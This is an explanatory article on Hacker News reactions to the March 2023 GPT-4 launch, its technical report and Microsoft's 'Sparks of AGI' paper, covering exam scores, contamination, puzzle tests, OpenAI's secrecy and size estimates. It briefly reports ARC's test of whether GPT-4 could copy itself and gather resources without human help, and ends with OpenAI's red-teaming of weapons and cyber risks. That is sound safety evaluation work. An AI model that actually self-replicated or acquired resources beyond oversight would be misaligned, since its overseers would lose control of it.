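# Hacker News on the GPT-4 launch, the technical report and "Sparks of AGI", March 2023

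## What was released in March 2023, and where did Hacker News discuss it?

The American company OpenAI released the artificial intelligence (AI) model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. On 22 March, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a paper describing an early version of GPT-4 as a first, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, argued over both. Their longest discussion of the model, the launch thread, began on release day, when the user e0m (2023) submitted OpenAI's web page under the title *GPT-4*.

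GPT-4 is a large language model. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The developers usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

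### OpenAI's release

OpenAI presented GPT-4 with an announcement on its website, a paper, a livestreamed demonstration and some short videos. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a public log of links, quoted the announcement's central passage the same day. In it, OpenAI described a model that accepts images and text, produces text, and is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but performs at a human level on various professional and academic tests. The most widely repeated example was a simulated bar exam, on which the model scored around the top tenth of test takers. OpenAI also wrote that it had spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, and that the results were its best so far, "though far from perfect", on factual accuracy and on staying within the limits the company had set.

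OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* as a 98-page PDF on 14 March 2023. The report gives test results but leaves out the model's size, design and training data. Willison recommended the appendices, which contain examples of elaborate prompts and of harmful answers before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them. OpenAI put the report on the preprint server arXiv a day later and has revised it five times, most recently in March 2024. The current version has 100 pages, so page numbers in 2023 comments may be slightly off.

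The system card starts on page 39 of the technical report, and OpenAI also published it as a separate 60-page document. It describes GPT-4's risks, the tests for them and the safeguards. In one test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

The next day, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, listed the few ways to use GPT-4. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, could chat with it. Developers who wanted to build it into their own software through the API had to join a waitlist or contribute to OpenAI Evals, a set of testing tools that the company had just made public. Only one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people, could use image input. Everyone else saw this feature only in demonstrations, such as one in which GPT-4 explained the joke in a photograph of a phone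 charger shaped like an old monitor plug.

Both restrictions lasted for months. OpenAI announced general availability of the API on 6 July and began rolling out image features in ChatGPT on 25 September, according to the dates on Plushcap (2023), a site that tracks how companies' posts perform on Hacker News.

Microsoft confirmed on launch day that the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, had already been running on GPT-4, so some people had used a version of the model for weeks without knowing it.

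### Microsoft's paper

Microsoft listed *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) (the Sparks paper) on its website on 22 March. In it, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and twelve colleagues reported experiments with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. Forum users could try the paper's puzzles only on the released model, so a wrong answer there did not show that the researchers had misreported what the earlier version did.

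On 23 March a Twitter user called DV pointed out that the Sparks paper's public source file still contained passages the researchers had marked not to print. The discovery soon reached Hacker News. Also on 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services, and commenters on the paper quickly brought them into the dispute about AGI.

### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, owns and funds Hacker News, whose staff describe themselves in the site's FAQ as editorially independent. The moderator users meet most often is Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang", according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News* article. Haiker's *what is hacker news*, a vendor's blog post, lists the site's readers as software engineers, start-up founders, product managers, researchers and investors. It is only a loose guide, but it fits how commenters in the launch thread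 introduced themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was president of Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, until 2019. In the launch thread, the commenter la64710 suspected that "something is being artificially done" to favour OpenAI over Google, which had announced AI products on the same day to mostly negative comments. The only evidence la64710 gave was the difference in tone. The thread also has a good deal of hostility to OpenAI near the top, much of it about the word "open" in the company's name, which is hard to reconcile with manipulation in OpenAI's favour.

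Users submit links, vote for the ones they like and comment underneath. The basic ranking formula divides a post's points by a power of its age:

rank score = points ÷ (age)^g

Programmers call the exponent g "gravity" because it pulls older posts down the page. If g were 2, a post four hours old would need four times the points of a post two hours old to hold the same place. Comments within a thread follow the same rule. Complaints from users, software against vote-rigging, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights attached to particular accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions also change the order. The staff say that nobody can work out a post's rank from votes and time alone. At least in the system that *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) analysed, the site recalculated a story's place mainly when somebody voted for it, so a story could stay too high for many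 minutes after people stopped voting.

Any user can vote a comment up, but only users with more than 500 points of "karma", roughly the upvotes on their own posts minus the downvotes, can vote one down. Established members therefore have more say than newcomers over which comments sink.

Readers cannot see how many points a comment has. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, hid the numbers in 2011 to discourage exchanges in which people "try to score points off one another". Users voted 2,376 to 1,772 to show the points in a poll he posted as pg (2011), but the numbers stayed hidden. Users can still see the scores of their own comments, as a participant noted a month later in the thread HNPoints (2011), *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?*. Comments with too many downvotes turn grey.

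The data feed that Hacker News offers to programmers does not include comment scores either. Its documentation, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy, defines a score for stories and poll options, but for comments it defines only the order in which they appear. A comment at the top of the launch thread was therefore popular, but only its writer and the forum's staff could know how many people voted for it.

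### The threads

The launch thread reached 4,091 points and 2,507 comments, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. Latent Space reported that within a day the thread was the eleventh most upvoted story in the forum's history. Among the posts about OpenAI that Plushcap lists for 2023, only the news of Altman's dismissal in November scored higher, with 5,710 points and 2,530 comments. The other threads on OpenAI's release were far smaller.

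| Title of the thread | Date (2023) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the launch thread) | 14 March | 4,091 |
| Khan Academy integrates GPT-4 as every student's customized tutor | 14 March | 399 |
| GPT4 is up to 6 times more expensive than GPT3.5 | 14 March | 192 |
| How Iceland is using GPT-4 to preserve its language | 14 March | 62 |
| Announcing GPT-4, a large multimodal model | 14 March | 13 |
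| GPT-4 Contributions | 15 March | 17 |
| GPT-4 System Card | 17 March | 272 |
| ChatGPT Plugins | 23 March | 1,875 |

Excluding the plugins thread, which drew 1,106 comments, the six smaller threads total 955 points, less than a quarter of the launch thread's total. This is partly because, under the forum's rules, moderators bury repeat submissions as duplicates, which concentrates debate about any big event in one thread. The second post of the announcement attracted little attention. The system card got its own thread three days after the release, with about a fifteenth of the launch thread's points. That thread is the closest thing on Plushcap's list to a separate discussion of the safety tests. Most of what users wrote about secrecy and ARC's experiment is therefore in the launch thread, among remarks on exam scores and prices.

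The headline of the thread on price depended on which model GPT-4 was compared with. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of input and 6 cents per thousand of output. A second version, which could take in 32,768 tokens (about 50 pages) at once, cost twice as much. In the launch thread, ivalm compared the highest of these prices, 12 cents, with GPT-3's and found it was six times as high. But OpenAI had been selling the model behind ChatGPT for 0.2 cents per thousand tokens since the start of the month, and GPT-4's output cost 30 to 60 times that. celestialcheese calculated that a request using the larger version's full capacity would cost about $2, not counting the answer.

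The Sparks paper came from Microsoft, so a list of OpenAI's posts does not include its discussion, the Sparks thread. That thread is item 35269590, and the launch thread is item 35154527. Hacker News numbers stories and comments in one series, which can mislead anyone following old links. For instance, item 35155143 looks like a second GPT-4 discussion but is a subthread of the launch thread, meaning one top-level comment and its replies.

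### What the surviving copies can support

Several websites keep partial copies of these discussions. One copy of the launch thread, headed with e0m's name, has top-level comments and usernames but no replies. Another has the highest-ranked subthreads, including usernames and replies. A copy of the Sparks thread lacks usernames, so it is unclear where one person's comment ends and another's reply begins.

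All this is good evidence of which arguments people made, but poor evidence of how many people agreed with them. The highest-ranked subthreads are the ones that voters liked, the votes are secret, and a single user can write twenty comments. RexTRO111 has published an archive of the forum's items for that month, *hacker-news-2023-03*, which gives each comment's writer, time and text, and the comment it answers. Somebody could in principle use it to sort the launch thread's 2,507 comments by position. The result would still describe only the people who chose to write, who may not resemble the much larger number who only read.

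The launch thread is also limited as evidence because the forum closes threads to new comments after two weeks. All of its comments therefore date from March 2023, and many come from people who had not yet used the model. Early on, the commenter overthrow followed the link to try GPT-4 and landed on a page still labelled "ChatGPT Feb 13 Version". Others asked the chatbot which model it was. helloplanets got the reply that it was not GPT-4, and kubb concluded from a similar answer that the new product was "still GPT-3, just fine tuned". That inference was weak, because a language model can't reliably identify its own version unless its developers supply that information, and kubb may well have been using the old model.

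Other users got access while the thread was open and posted transcripts of puzzles and code. The copy of top-level comments gives the date of each comment but not the hour, so unless a commenter described a test, it is often unclear whether they judged GPT-4 by using it or by reading OpenAI's account of it.

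## Did commenters believe the claims about what GPT-4 could do?

In the surviving comments, few people denied that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. Commenters mostly argued about whether the improvement came from reasoning or memorization, and how far people should rely on the model at work.

### Exam scores

OpenAI's technical report lists dozens of test results. These are some that commenters in e0m's launch thread argued about:

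| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213, about the 10th percentile | 298, about the 90th percentile |
| LSAT, for entry to law school (120 to 180) | 149, about the 40th percentile | 163, about the 88th percentile |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
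| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12, its harder version (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |

Atreiden found the results "terrifying", partly because they mistakenly thought the jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth was on the LSAT rather than the bar exam. jononomo, who had taught the LSAT for several years, said GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 was the lowest that gives an applicant a shot at a decent law school.

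belter saw the three hard LeetCode problems as proof that GPT-4 was "still a glorified pattern matching and pattern creation engine". That was the row with the least progress. Across all three levels, GPT-4 solved 55 of 166 problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20. Hard problems also defeat most people. In the Sparks paper, Microsoft's researchers tried 100 problems posted after October 2022, and GPT-4 solved 10.7% of the hard ones at the first attempt, against an average of 7% for LeetCode's users. Those problems may not all have been new, since many LeetCode problems come from job interviews that candidates have already described online. A cleaner test came in September 2025, when an OpenAI system solved all twelve newly written problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

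netvarun noticed that GPT-4 had done worse than its predecessor on the AMC 10. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and gives six points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank. Guessing throughout would earn 30 points on average, which is what GPT-4 got, and handing in an empty paper would earn 37.5. With so few questions, the drop from 36 may be chance, but the score is no evidence of mathematical ability.

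Other commenters suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions. next_xibalba asked whether the model had just memorised the exams, and amelius pointed out that exams are often similar from one year to the next. OpenAI had admitted that the model saw "a minority of the problems" in training. cma replied that a minority could be 49%, and that readers should now treat the company's wording as they would an opponent's.

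According to the technical report's appendix, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question, ignoring spaces and symbols. It found none of the bar exam's questions, 39% of the LSAT's, 79% and 92% of those in two school English exams, and all of those in a graduate writing test. So cma was right to be suspicious, and "a minority" was wrong for three of the exams. It is less clear that contamination raised GPT-4's scores. The English exams were among its worst results, and its LSAT score rose from 163, which OpenAI reported, to 169 when OpenAI left out the questions it had found. Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* suggests that the excluded questions may have been the hardest on some exams, and disputes OpenAI's conclusion that contamination had little effect overall.

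OpenAI's search could also miss reworded questions, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued a week after the launch in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They tried problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. Its training data mostly ended that month. This is better evidence of memorisation than anything in the thread, though it concerns programming, not law. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the search on the exams, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) still lists the bar exam's clean result as impossible to verify.

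afavour had a different objection, which would hold even without contamination. Exams are narrow, with clear marking criteria and plenty of published examples, so "going from LSAT to general thinking is still a very, very big leap". Narayanan and Kapoor agreed. VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* took up their argument that language models acquire and use knowledge differently from people. An exam works for people because somebody who passes can usually do related things that the exam leaves out, and there was little reason to assume this of GPT-4.

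The bar exam percentile has held up badly. OpenAI cited no source for it, and the exam's administrators publish no official percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez traced the figure to charts from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they make an easy comparison group. Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time, assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. The official data put their mean at 287.6. The spread of the scores follows from the pass mark and the share of candidates who fail:

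standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the pass mark. It is negative because most first-timers pass, so the pass mark is below the mean. GPT-4's score of 298 is only 10.4 points above the mean, so its rank drops sharply.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
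| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(For people who passed, Martínez's abstract has 48th in place of 45th.)

The score of 298 is itself open to question, because the graders of GPT-4's essays did not follow the official procedure. GPT-4 very probably still passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158, and the most common pass mark is 270, so the essays needed 112 points and received 140. The graders would have had to overrate them by more than 28 points for GPT-4 to fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) says that whether GPT-4 passed at all depended heavily on the marking and scaling, which seems too strong. GPT-4 was nowhere near the top tenth of ordinary candidates, but it was still a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which the same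 method puts at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers.

### River crossings and feathers

Some commenters got around memorised answers by altering famous puzzles. In the usual river crossing, a farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a boat that carries one of them at a time. The farmer cannot leave the wolf with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. Imnimo gave GPT-4 a cabbage, a goat and a lion, and ruled out leaving the lion with either of the others. The lion now conflicts with both other items, as the goat does in the original, so it has to cross first:

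1. Take the lion across and return alone.
2. Take the cabbage across and bring the lion back.
3. Leave the lion, take the goat across and return alone.
4. Take the lion across.

GPT-4 took the goat across first, as in the familiar version of the puzzle, which left the lion with the cabbage. It repeated the plan after Imnimo pointed out the mistake. Imnimo could not tell whether GPT-4 was able to reason but had fallen back on the memorised puzzle, or whether its apparent reasoning had been memory all along.

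mritchie712 told GPT-4 not to take the goat in the first step, and it then got the puzzle right. The hint gave away a lot, because it left only two possible first moves, but the model still had to work out the rest. gniv replaced the names with "type C", "type G" and "type L" and got a correct solution straight away. As dullcrisp noticed, though, the answer added that C and G must never be alone together, a rule nobody had given. The solution even breaks that rule, since its first step leaves C and G on the bank. The moves were right and the explanation came from the old puzzle.

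jsheard's example was simpler. Asked whether two pounds of bricks weigh more than one pound of feathers, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, as in the well-known trick question with one pound of each. Laaas reported that the new model got both this and the river crossing right. ldhough swapped the materials and was told by GPT-4 that a pound of bricks outweighs two pounds of feathers. Bing's chatbot gave spotplay a wrong answer too, along with a link to the Hacker News thread in which people were discussing the question.

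People make this kind of mistake too. BoiledCabbage skimmed Imnimo's puzzle, mistook it for the usual one, and nearly posted a correction explaining why the goat should go first.

These trials are weak evidence about GPT-4 in particular. gniv did not name the model, and kvetching noticed that the web address of the paid service still contained the name of an older model. Few people repeated a test, although a chatbot picks its words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. silverlake was more careful and had tried altered logic puzzles on GPT-3 some months earlier. It did poorly on them, while GPT-4 solved a few.

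River crossings came up again in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs of people that takes 11. The researchers suspected that the web has few worked examples of the larger crossings. Critics soon found that some of the paper's biggest crossings have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. The three-pair puzzle can be solved, though, and the failure there looks much like what Imnimo saw.

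### Text prediction or reasoning?

Imnimo's puzzle started a long dispute. albertgoeswoof argued that a language model only predicts the most likely text, so it is very unlikely to produce a logical answer that is absent from its training data. thomastjeffery argued that for the model's answers to be reliable, the training data would need a correct answer beside every variation of every question.

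LeanderK replied that this ignores generalisation. Training can push a network towards rules that fit many examples, including ones it has never seen, because rules take less room than a list of answers. Probably the best point in the exchange came from red75prime, who said that in a textbook of logic puzzles, the most likely next text is the correct solution, so a good enough predictor would have to get the puzzles right. "It predicts text" describes what developers train a model to do, but not how the network does it.

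As evidence, jakewins and kromem cited an experiment with the board game Othello from *Emergent World Representations*, an October 2022 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, changing their colour. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After one version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, about 0.01% of the moves it generated were illegal.

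The researchers next looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a second small network, to predict from the first one's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also altered the activity to "flip" a disc. The predicted legal moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the network used something like a board to predict moves.

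Commenters got several details wrong. RC_ITR believed that the researchers had fine-tuned an existing GPT model on Othello games, but they trained the network from scratch. RC_ITR also proposed testing it on a bigger board, with a square such as N13. The network had no token for such squares, so it would have failed whether or not it understood the game. thomastjeffery wrote that the training data already contained the board positions, but it contained only moves. thomastjeffery also complained that the model could not invent a winning strategy, which was irrelevant for a network trained on random play. wruza made the fairer objection that a specialised network's success proves little about a general chatbot, and that ChatGPT soon lost track of the pieces when people played chess with it.

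By 2025 researchers could look inside general chatbots too. In March of that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found that the model added numbers by one method but, when asked how, described the method taught in school. This resembles gniv's example of a correct solution with the wrong explanation. Their technique gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

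Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported less favorable results in July 2025. They trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted the paths well. But when they adapted it to calculate forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. Their Othello networks often tracked just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. So networks do learn internal models, as kromem and LeanderK argued, but these can be partial and tied to the task.

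The claim that a model can't get beyond the answers in its training data can no longer be defended. stefl14, a sceptic, wrote that if this kind of training could discover real algorithms, language models would be pushing the boundaries of mathematics, and by 2026 they were. LeanderK was right that GPT-4 was limited by performing a fixed number of steps for each token. killerstorm suggested getting around this by making the model write out its thinking, so that each written step becomes input for the next. OpenAI built its o1 model around this idea in September 2024, and other companies followed.

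### A "second opinion machine"

hooande was less interested in puzzles than in the context length of GPT-4's larger version, meaning the amount of text it could take in at once, which was roughly 25,000 words. A doctor could enter a patient's whole history, or a lawyer a whole case, and ask what they had missed. hooande called this a "Second Opinion machine" and put the price at several cents, far too low for a full prompt.

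geysersam asked whether the model would reason as well over 32,000 tokens as over 1,000. It was a good question. In *Lost in the Middle*, published in July 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the start or end of a long prompt much better than information in the middle. Context lengths have since passed a million tokens, but when the company Chroma tested 18 models in July 2025, their performance still became less reliable as the input grew.

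OpenAI's livestream included a tax calculation, which OkGoDoIt took to mean that GPT-4 had read the entire US tax code. regulation_d objected that the code has more than a million words, far too many to fit in the model's context window. GPT-4 calculated that a couple with a taxable income of $54,981 in 2018 owed $10,597.68, charging 28% on income above $36,900. The arithmetic is correct, but it used the statute's old rates from 1993, probably because the model followed the text it was given. Under the 2018 rates, the couple owed $6,216.72. Nobody in the surviving subthread noticed the error.

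light_hue_1 predicted just this sort of lapse, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. People come to rely on a tool that is usually right, stop checking, and miss the error when the tool does. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the idea on 27 radiologists in a study published in May 2023. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Lawyers had their own warning in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two of them and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

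The thread's best-informed argument about jobs was also about radiology. aabajian, who was finishing a fellowship in the field, recalled the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. aabajian asked how anyone could believe that computers would never read scans if GPT-4 could explain a joke photograph of a phone charger, and expected radiologists to end up signing off on automatic reports for less money per scan.

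haldujai, another radiologist, answered that naming a charger is much easier than telling an infection from a cancer that looks the same. The diagnosis may depend on earlier scans and the patient's history, and radiologists also perform biopsies and advise other doctors. Nor is finding more always better, because false alarms lead to harmful tests and treatment. haldujai expected trials to take five to ten years, and law and insurance another five to ten.

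So far haldujai has been closer to right about jobs. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that US hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad.

The technology has moved faster than the job market. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases from September 2025, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best AI model 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more breast cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Results published in January 2026 showed that no more cancers were diagnosed between screenings than with the usual two human readers.

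aabajian's forecast about pay may also be starting to come true. In 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, cut the value it assigns to doctors' work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, including reading scans, on the grounds that doctors become more efficient at them. The cut applies whether or not a radiologist uses AI.

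## How did commenters judge OpenAI's secrecy and its safety tests?

Many readers of the launch thread opened the technical report to find out how GPT-4 worked. OpenAI disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the usual network design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data. The company withheld the model's size, details of its design and training data, the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method, citing competition and safety. At least nine people quoted the sentence about what was withheld in top-level comments in e0m's thread, and several of them mocked the word "open".

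Even the findings that OpenAI did share had gaps. It had predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. The formula was:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. But OpenAI did not publish a, b or c, and its chart shows computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so nobody could work out the total.

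### Competition or safety?

mk_stjames called the secrecy "a slap in the face" to the academics whose work OpenAI had built on, and was most annoyed that the company would not even give the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. OrangeMusic thought competition was the real reason. Madmallard went further and wrote that safety had "nothing to do with it", and that OpenAI was using a popular fear of AGI to gain power over the market.

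The best evidence on this is Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published in The Verge the day after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable of harm. So OrangeMusic was right about March 2023, and Madmallard overstated the case. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had given up its founding promise to collaborate freely with other researchers, Sutskever said, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected everyone to see within a few years that releasing powerful AI openly was unwise.

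OpenAI may have had a third reason for its secrecy. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, a Twitter thread that went viral on launch day, Schmidt (2023) suspected that hiding the training data also made it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and he did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. This doesn't prove the motive, but the legal risk was real. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over training data in December 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

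On LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI risk, some people welcomed the secrecy. One quoted the sentence that had annoyed Hacker News commenters and wrote, "Wow, that's good, right?" Another said that experts could guess many of GPT-4's methods from published papers, but that a company would need more than guesses to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on a rival model. Exact formulas, and especially a list of what had failed, might have let a new competitor start months or years earlier. On this view, the competitive and safety reasons for secrecy are hard to separate, because slowing competitors also slows the race to build more dangerous models.

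eeY3Eech drew the opposite conclusion. If companies keep their safety work to themselves, each has to choose between repeating it and getting to market faster, and some will choose speed.

### Who should hold the model?

detrites worried less about rivals than about the few people at OpenAI who controlled GPT-4. Somebody could force them to hand it over in secret, whereas if everyone had access, no single bad actor could have a hidden advantage. 6gvONxR4sf7o asked why anyone would prefer giving the model to bad actors immediately over leaving it with people who think about safety and might one day have to give it up. autoexec replied that people should be able to judge the dangers for themselves instead of depending on a company's benevolence.

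detrites's argument is strongest where rivals can cancel out each other's advantage, as they might with propaganda. It is weak for biological weapons, because a single attacker is enough and giving everyone else the same model may not help the victims. A developer also can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

This exchange was also about access to GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI's report could not have provided, because nobody can run the model from its parameter count. Publishing a description, publishing a full recipe and releasing the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) carry quite different risks, but commenters on both sides tended to call them all "openness".

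Others defended OpenAI because people could at least use the product. swatcoder compared the launch to the staged demonstrations of old technology conferences and suspected a superficial update. dmix answered that anyone could compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and dx034 noted that any member of the public could subscribe, whereas companies had often sold such products only to large businesses. This was a good answer to swatcoder, but it did not address whazor's complaint that users could no longer tell how OpenAI had fixed earlier flaws, or what the drawbacks of the fixes were. Schmidt argued that people need to know what a model learned from to decide where not to use it. Trying the model is a poor substitute for that knowledge, since a user may not think to test the case in which it fails. Outsiders also could not check whether the training data had included the test questions.

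### Guessing the size

With no official figure, commenters made their own estimates. ivalm, who had found that GPT-4's highest price was six times GPT-3's, assumed that its size had grown in proportion. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters:

6 × 175 billion ≈ 1 trillion

The method produces a different size estimate for each price on OpenAI's list. The version of GPT-4 that took in 8,000 tokens cost half as much, which would make it half the size, although OpenAI presented the two as the same model with different context lengths. The model behind ChatGPT cost a tenth as much as GPT-3 and would have only 17.5 billion parameters. Prices also reflect the length of the text, the efficiency of the software, and what the company thinks customers will pay.

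doctoboggan expected GPT-4 to be barely larger than GPT-3, or even smaller. This guess relied on DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. The best use of a given amount of computing was about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A LessWrong user supplied the missing quantity by estimating how much computing OpenAI had: 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each performing 300 trillion operations a second at 50% efficiency, for 90 days of 86,400 seconds.

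25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and 20N tokens, that comes to 120N² operations, so N would be about 500 billion. On these assumptions GPT-4 would be nearly three times the size of GPT-3.

espadrine questioned an assumption behind both estimates, which was that the model uses all its parameters for every token. The guess was a "mixture of experts", as in Google's Switch Transformer. In this design, some layers of the network contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks which of them will process each token. The total number of parameters can then be very large without making each answer much more expensive. espadrine concluded that GPT-4 probably had more parameters than GPT-3, but that the number meant less than it used to.

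That guess has held up best. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) reported in July that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them at a time. Most of the details were paywalled, but summaries soon leaked, describing about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which process each token. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the same total for OpenAI's best model in a March 2024 speech.

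If the leak is right, each token passes through about 222 billion expert parameters, plus the parts that all tokens share. ivalm's trillion was therefore closer to the total, but doctoboggan was not far off on the number of parameters used for each token. GPT-4's output cost three to six times as much as GPT-3's but would have needed perhaps one and a half times the computation per token, which is another reason not to infer size from price.

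In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are parts of a single network, and the router can choose different ones for every token, so there are no separate drafts to combine. This design confused people in a later Hacker News thread about a rumour that GPT-4 consisted of eight models. One commenter doubted the rumour because GPT-4's answers were too coherent, and expected noticeable breaks where one model handed over to another.

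### Openness since 2023

Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because others could copy it, and they expected several companies to match the model soon. In e0m's thread, cuuupid had doubted that anyone outside OpenAI would match GPT-4 for "the next couple years at least", while chucklenorris expected open models to overtake OpenAI's slowly. Rivals caught up sooner than cuuupid expected. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes in March 2024, and that July Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as GPT-4 on many tests.

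OpenAI then partly changed course. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, though not all his colleagues agreed and the issue wasn't the company's top priority. That August, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with weights that anyone could download. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. This was close to what MagicMoonlight had asked for in the launch thread, a model a business could run on its own server without sending its data to OpenAI.

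OpenAI also published the models' parameter counts and the number of experts in each, though not their training data. So Sutskever's prediction that everyone would come to see open release as unwise has failed so far, even at the company he co-founded. But he was talking about much more powerful systems, and OpenAI still doesn't release the weights of its best models.

Open weights are now common, but companies rarely disclose how they build their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing, two of the things the GPT-4 report left out. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

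The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, still trail by some months.

### Red-teaming and refusals

Red-teaming means having people attack or misuse a system to find its dangers before release. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for this, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Some compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about weapons and found that it could save hours of research, although its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

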